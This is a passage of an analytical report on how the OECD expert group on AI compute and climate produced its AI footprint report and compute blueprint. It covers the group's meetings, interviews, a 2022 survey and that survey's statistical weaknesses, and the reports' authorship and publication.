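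The OECD gives two incompatible accounts of how often the group met. The AI footprint report states that the group had met every three to four weeks since April 2021, which would mean 13 to 17 meetings a year. Two pages later, the report counts eight meetings between April 2021 and April 2022, or about one every six weeks. The blueprint repeats both figures.

The count of eight meetings comes from a passage on how the group defined AI compute, so it may cover only the meetings on that subject. Or the group may have planned to meet every three to four weeks but met less often. Eight is the safer figure for the first year because it is an actual count for a stated period.

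In December 2021, eight months after the first meeting, CDEP received a scoping note that set out the next steps. These steps, which the OECD presents as leading to the blueprint, seem to have been a review of existing measures and an analysis of gaps, since the OECD describes both right after mentioning the note.

### The review of existing measures

The group looked for indicators, datasets and rough proxies that others had already produced, to avoid duplicating them. An annex to the blueprint lists these sources and the part of the framework each might serve, often with a note on the source's weaknesses.

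The OECD concluded that very few tools for measuring AI compute existed. An MIT index of cloud services ranks 76 countries but does not include the specific data and methods behind its scores. An earlier OECD study used national economic statistics to estimate how much businesses spend on cloud services, but many countries have little or no data in the relevant categories.

A second annex lists indicators that the group was still discussing. Some, such as the number of times a national AI plan mentions compute initiatives, would be easy to collect but of little use for measuring capacity. Far more useful indicators, such as each business sector's spending on computing infrastructure, would require companies' cooperation.

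### The interviews

The OECD also interviewed more than 25 experts. The AI footprint report lists 25 people from outside the group and its GPAI partners whom the OECD consulted. They include Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies the energy use of AI models; Dirk Messner of the German Environment Agency; and Piyawut Srichaikul of Thailand's national supercomputer centre. Three of the 25 worked in other parts of the OECD.

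The blueprint gives the same total but no names, so the two reports probably drew on the same interviews. If so, the experts suited the environmental report better, because many specialised in climate, energy or water and few had an obvious background in measuring national computing capacity.

Some interviewees also worked for organisations that the OECD presented as good examples. The AI footprint report has a box on DeepMind's use of AI to cut the energy needed for cooling, and three DeepMind employees were among the experts. Another box, whose only source is the company, praises the Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway, which also had an employee among the experts.

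### The 2022 survey

The group ran a public survey in March and April 2022. One member advertised it on a European Commission discussion site, in Futurium's *[OECD AI Compute Task Force] Survey*, inviting users and suppliers of AI compute and anyone else with detailed technical knowledge to take part. The post asked readers to forward the survey to colleagues and share it on LinkedIn and Twitter. Gregg Barrett, another member, gave much the same text to a network of supercomputing specialists, as shown in EE HPC WG's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Working Group 2/08/2022 Meeting Report* (2022).

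Both invitations still used the name "AI Compute Task Force", although the survey already covered environmental impacts. The group therefore probably changed its name between March and September 2022, after the environmental work had begun.

The survey had 118 respondents. Of the 117 who gave their sector, 37% worked in the private sector, 30% in academia and 20% in government. Of all 118, 24% were in the United States, 18% in the EU, 14% in Canada, 8% in Mexico, 18% in the rest of Latin America and the Caribbean, 5% in Asia, and 2% each in the United Kingdom and Africa. Nearly two-thirds of respondents belonged to organisations with more than 250 people.

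Far fewer people answered some of the questions about compute itself:

| Question | Number answering | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does your organisation measure how much AI compute it has? | 78 | 27% yes, 22% sometimes, 31% no, 20% did not know |
| Does it have trouble getting enough? | 77 | 52% yes, 30% no, 18% did not know |
| What are the top barriers? | 108 | 44% cost, 20% expertise, 13% availability, 5% suitability |
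| What share of its annual costs goes on AI compute? | 77 | 5% none, 26% between 10% and 40%, 3% half or more, 37% did not know |

A further question, on how many staff manage and use AI compute, had 85 answers.

Some of these numbers are odd. At least 31 of the 108 people who named a barrier had not answered when asked whether they had any trouble, so the 44% does not describe only organisations that were short of compute. The OECD's spending percentages add up to just 71%. The OECD refers to "118 complete responses" in the blueprint's methods section, but in the annex it describes the same 118 people as having "partially or fully completed" the survey. The annex must be right, given how many people skipped questions.

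The AI footprint report covers the environmental part of the survey. The OECD asked whether respondents measured their environmental impact, whether that impact influenced them, and whether they wanted outside providers to measure it. It published the answers only as charts in an annex, and the report's discussion of measurement gaps cites no percentages from them.

According to the OECD, 116 people answered each of these questions, a surprisingly high number for a section that the EE HPC WG notice described as optional and meant for people with relevant expertise. The OECD may have counted people who opened the section and said they did not know.

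### Why the survey cannot produce national estimates

In its survey, the OECD asked whether organisations measured their compute, but none of the published questions covered how much they had. Even a perfect sample therefore could not have shown any country's total compute. Averaging the responses would not help either, because a large cloud company and a small university laboratory each count as one response.

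The sample was also self-selected. In a random sample, everyone has a known chance of selection, so statisticians can estimate how far off the result might be. Here, people took part because they saw a link and were interested enough to follow it. The regional shares probably reflect who shared the link more than where AI compute is. Asia's 5% is about six people, for a region that includes China and Japan, and the United Kingdom's 2% is two or three.

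Missing answers add further uncertainty. About 21 people reported that their organisations had tools for measuring AI compute, but 40 of the 118 respondents skipped the question. The true share among respondents could be anywhere from 18%, if none of those 40 had such tools, to 52%, if all of them did. The published figure of 27% is right for all respondents only if the people who skipped the question resembled those who answered it. There is no particular reason to believe they did, since people may well have skipped it because they did not know the answer.

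Only about a quarter of the survey's respondents had measurement tools in place, even though it targeted people who knew about AI compute. The share would probably be lower among organisations in general. Though rough, this evidence supports the group's view that governments could not simply collect existing figures and add them up, since many organisations had none.

The OECD acknowledged part of the problem by calling the results "preliminary" and suggesting that governments, companies and universities take part in systematic data collection in the group's next phase.

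### The data that companies kept private

The most serious limit on both reports was that the companies with the best data had little reason to share it. VentureBeat noted in January 2021 that businesses could volunteer information but were not obliged to. By the time of the blueprint, the OECD still could not obtain some national and customer data because of commercial secrecy.

The OECD had to rely mainly on public data, academic papers and the members' knowledge. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also used public data for their later count of cloud regions.

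The OECD also listed several narrower limits. The blueprint mainly covers machine learning and leaves out the computing needed to clean and prepare data before training. The AI footprint report does not examine phones and other connected devices in depth, because nobody had established how much AI compute they account for. Data on water use and on the full life of the hardware were especially scarce.

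### Who wrote the reports

Celine Caira, an economist and policy analyst at the OECD, led the drafting of both reports. She shared the lead on the AI footprint report with Johannes Leon Kirnberger, the OECD's consultant on AI and climate. Caira also helped to manage the group, according to her profile from the Research Coordination Network on the Digital Economy and the Environment. Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI contributed to the blueprint. Karine Perset contributed to both reports, and four other OECD officials provided advice and oversight.

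The OECD credits the other members with "input and review". On the group's web page, the OECD wrote that the co-chairs "lead the work of the expert group", but the Secretariat decided how to turn months of comments into a single text. The published reports record no votes or dissenting opinions, so people named in the acknowledgements took part but did not necessarily agree with everything in the report.

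The reports are best understood as the Secretariat's account of what it learned from the group, in a form governments were willing to approve. Some parts are more clearly the members' work. The OECD credits the group with the definition of AI compute and two sample country profiles, one for an emerging economy and one for an advanced economy. It also says the advice on national compute plans came from "extensive discussions" with members.

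CDEP's approval allowed the OECD to publish the reports, but it did not commit any government to following their advice. Approval may also have made the text more cautious, since delegates could object to wording that embarrassed their countries. Without the earlier drafts, it is impossible to tell how much the text changed.

### The work with Project RAISE

Members of GPAI's Project RAISE (Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment), part of its working group on responsible AI, also contributed to the AI footprint report. The project's co-chairs were Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University, Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society, a think tank, and Lee Tiedrich of Duke University. The OECD lists them and five other project members among the people it consulted, including David Rolnick of McGill University, who had studied how machine learning could help tackle climate change.

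The two groups helped compile an overview of existing and emerging ways to measure AI's environmental impacts. Project RAISE added expertise that the Expert Group was short of, because the Expert Group had mostly recruited people who knew about computing. The project's specialists probably had more influence on the sections about AI's uses, such as forecasting the weather or managing electricity grids, than on those about hardware.

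Kirnberger seems to have been the main link between the two sides. CEIMIA, the Montreal centre that supported GPAI's work, lists him as a project manager on its page about the OECD report, so he had a role in both organisations, though perhaps not at the same time.

According to a note at the front of the report, it reflects the opinions of the GPAI experts involved and not necessarily the official views of GPAI's members. CDEP formally approved the report, so the governments in the OECD committee had endorsed its publication while those in GPAI had not, although many countries belonged to both.

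The OECD launched the report on 15 November 2022 at COP27, that year's United Nations climate conference. The event page, OECD's *What is the environmental footprint of artificial intelligence?* (2022), listed a 75-minute session. According to the OECD programme, Caira and Kirnberger presented the findings, and Strier and Tiedrich joined the panel for the Expert Group and Project RAISE. Costa Rica's deputy energy minister was also on the panel, adding a speaker from outside the wealthy countries that dominated the research.

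### Approval, publication and delay

CDEP approved the AI footprint report on 28 September 2022, about seven weeks before the launch. It approved the blueprint on 23 December, and the OECD published it on 28 February 2023.

The blueprint appeared 15 to 17 months after the autumn 2021 target that Global Government Forum had reported, and the OECD was still describing the list of possible indicators as "under discussion". The AI footprint report had referred to the forthcoming blueprint by a more modest and more accurate title, which ended in "Existing measurement tools and preliminary findings".

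The original timetable was unrealistic because the group did not meet until April 2021, which left about six months to agree on a definition, review existing measures and design a framework. The environmental report probably added to the delay, as it was not part of the original plan and Caira led the drafting of both reports.

The OECD published revised versions of the blueprint in April and June 2023. According to the original abstract, which is still on the OECD series listing, no country "has data on, or a targeted plan for," its AI compute capacity. By June the OECD had changed "data" to "sufficient data". The original claim was too strong, since the blueprint itself mentions reviews of computing needs in Canada and the United Kingdom. The OECD did not explain the correction, and it is unclear whether CDEP had to approve it.
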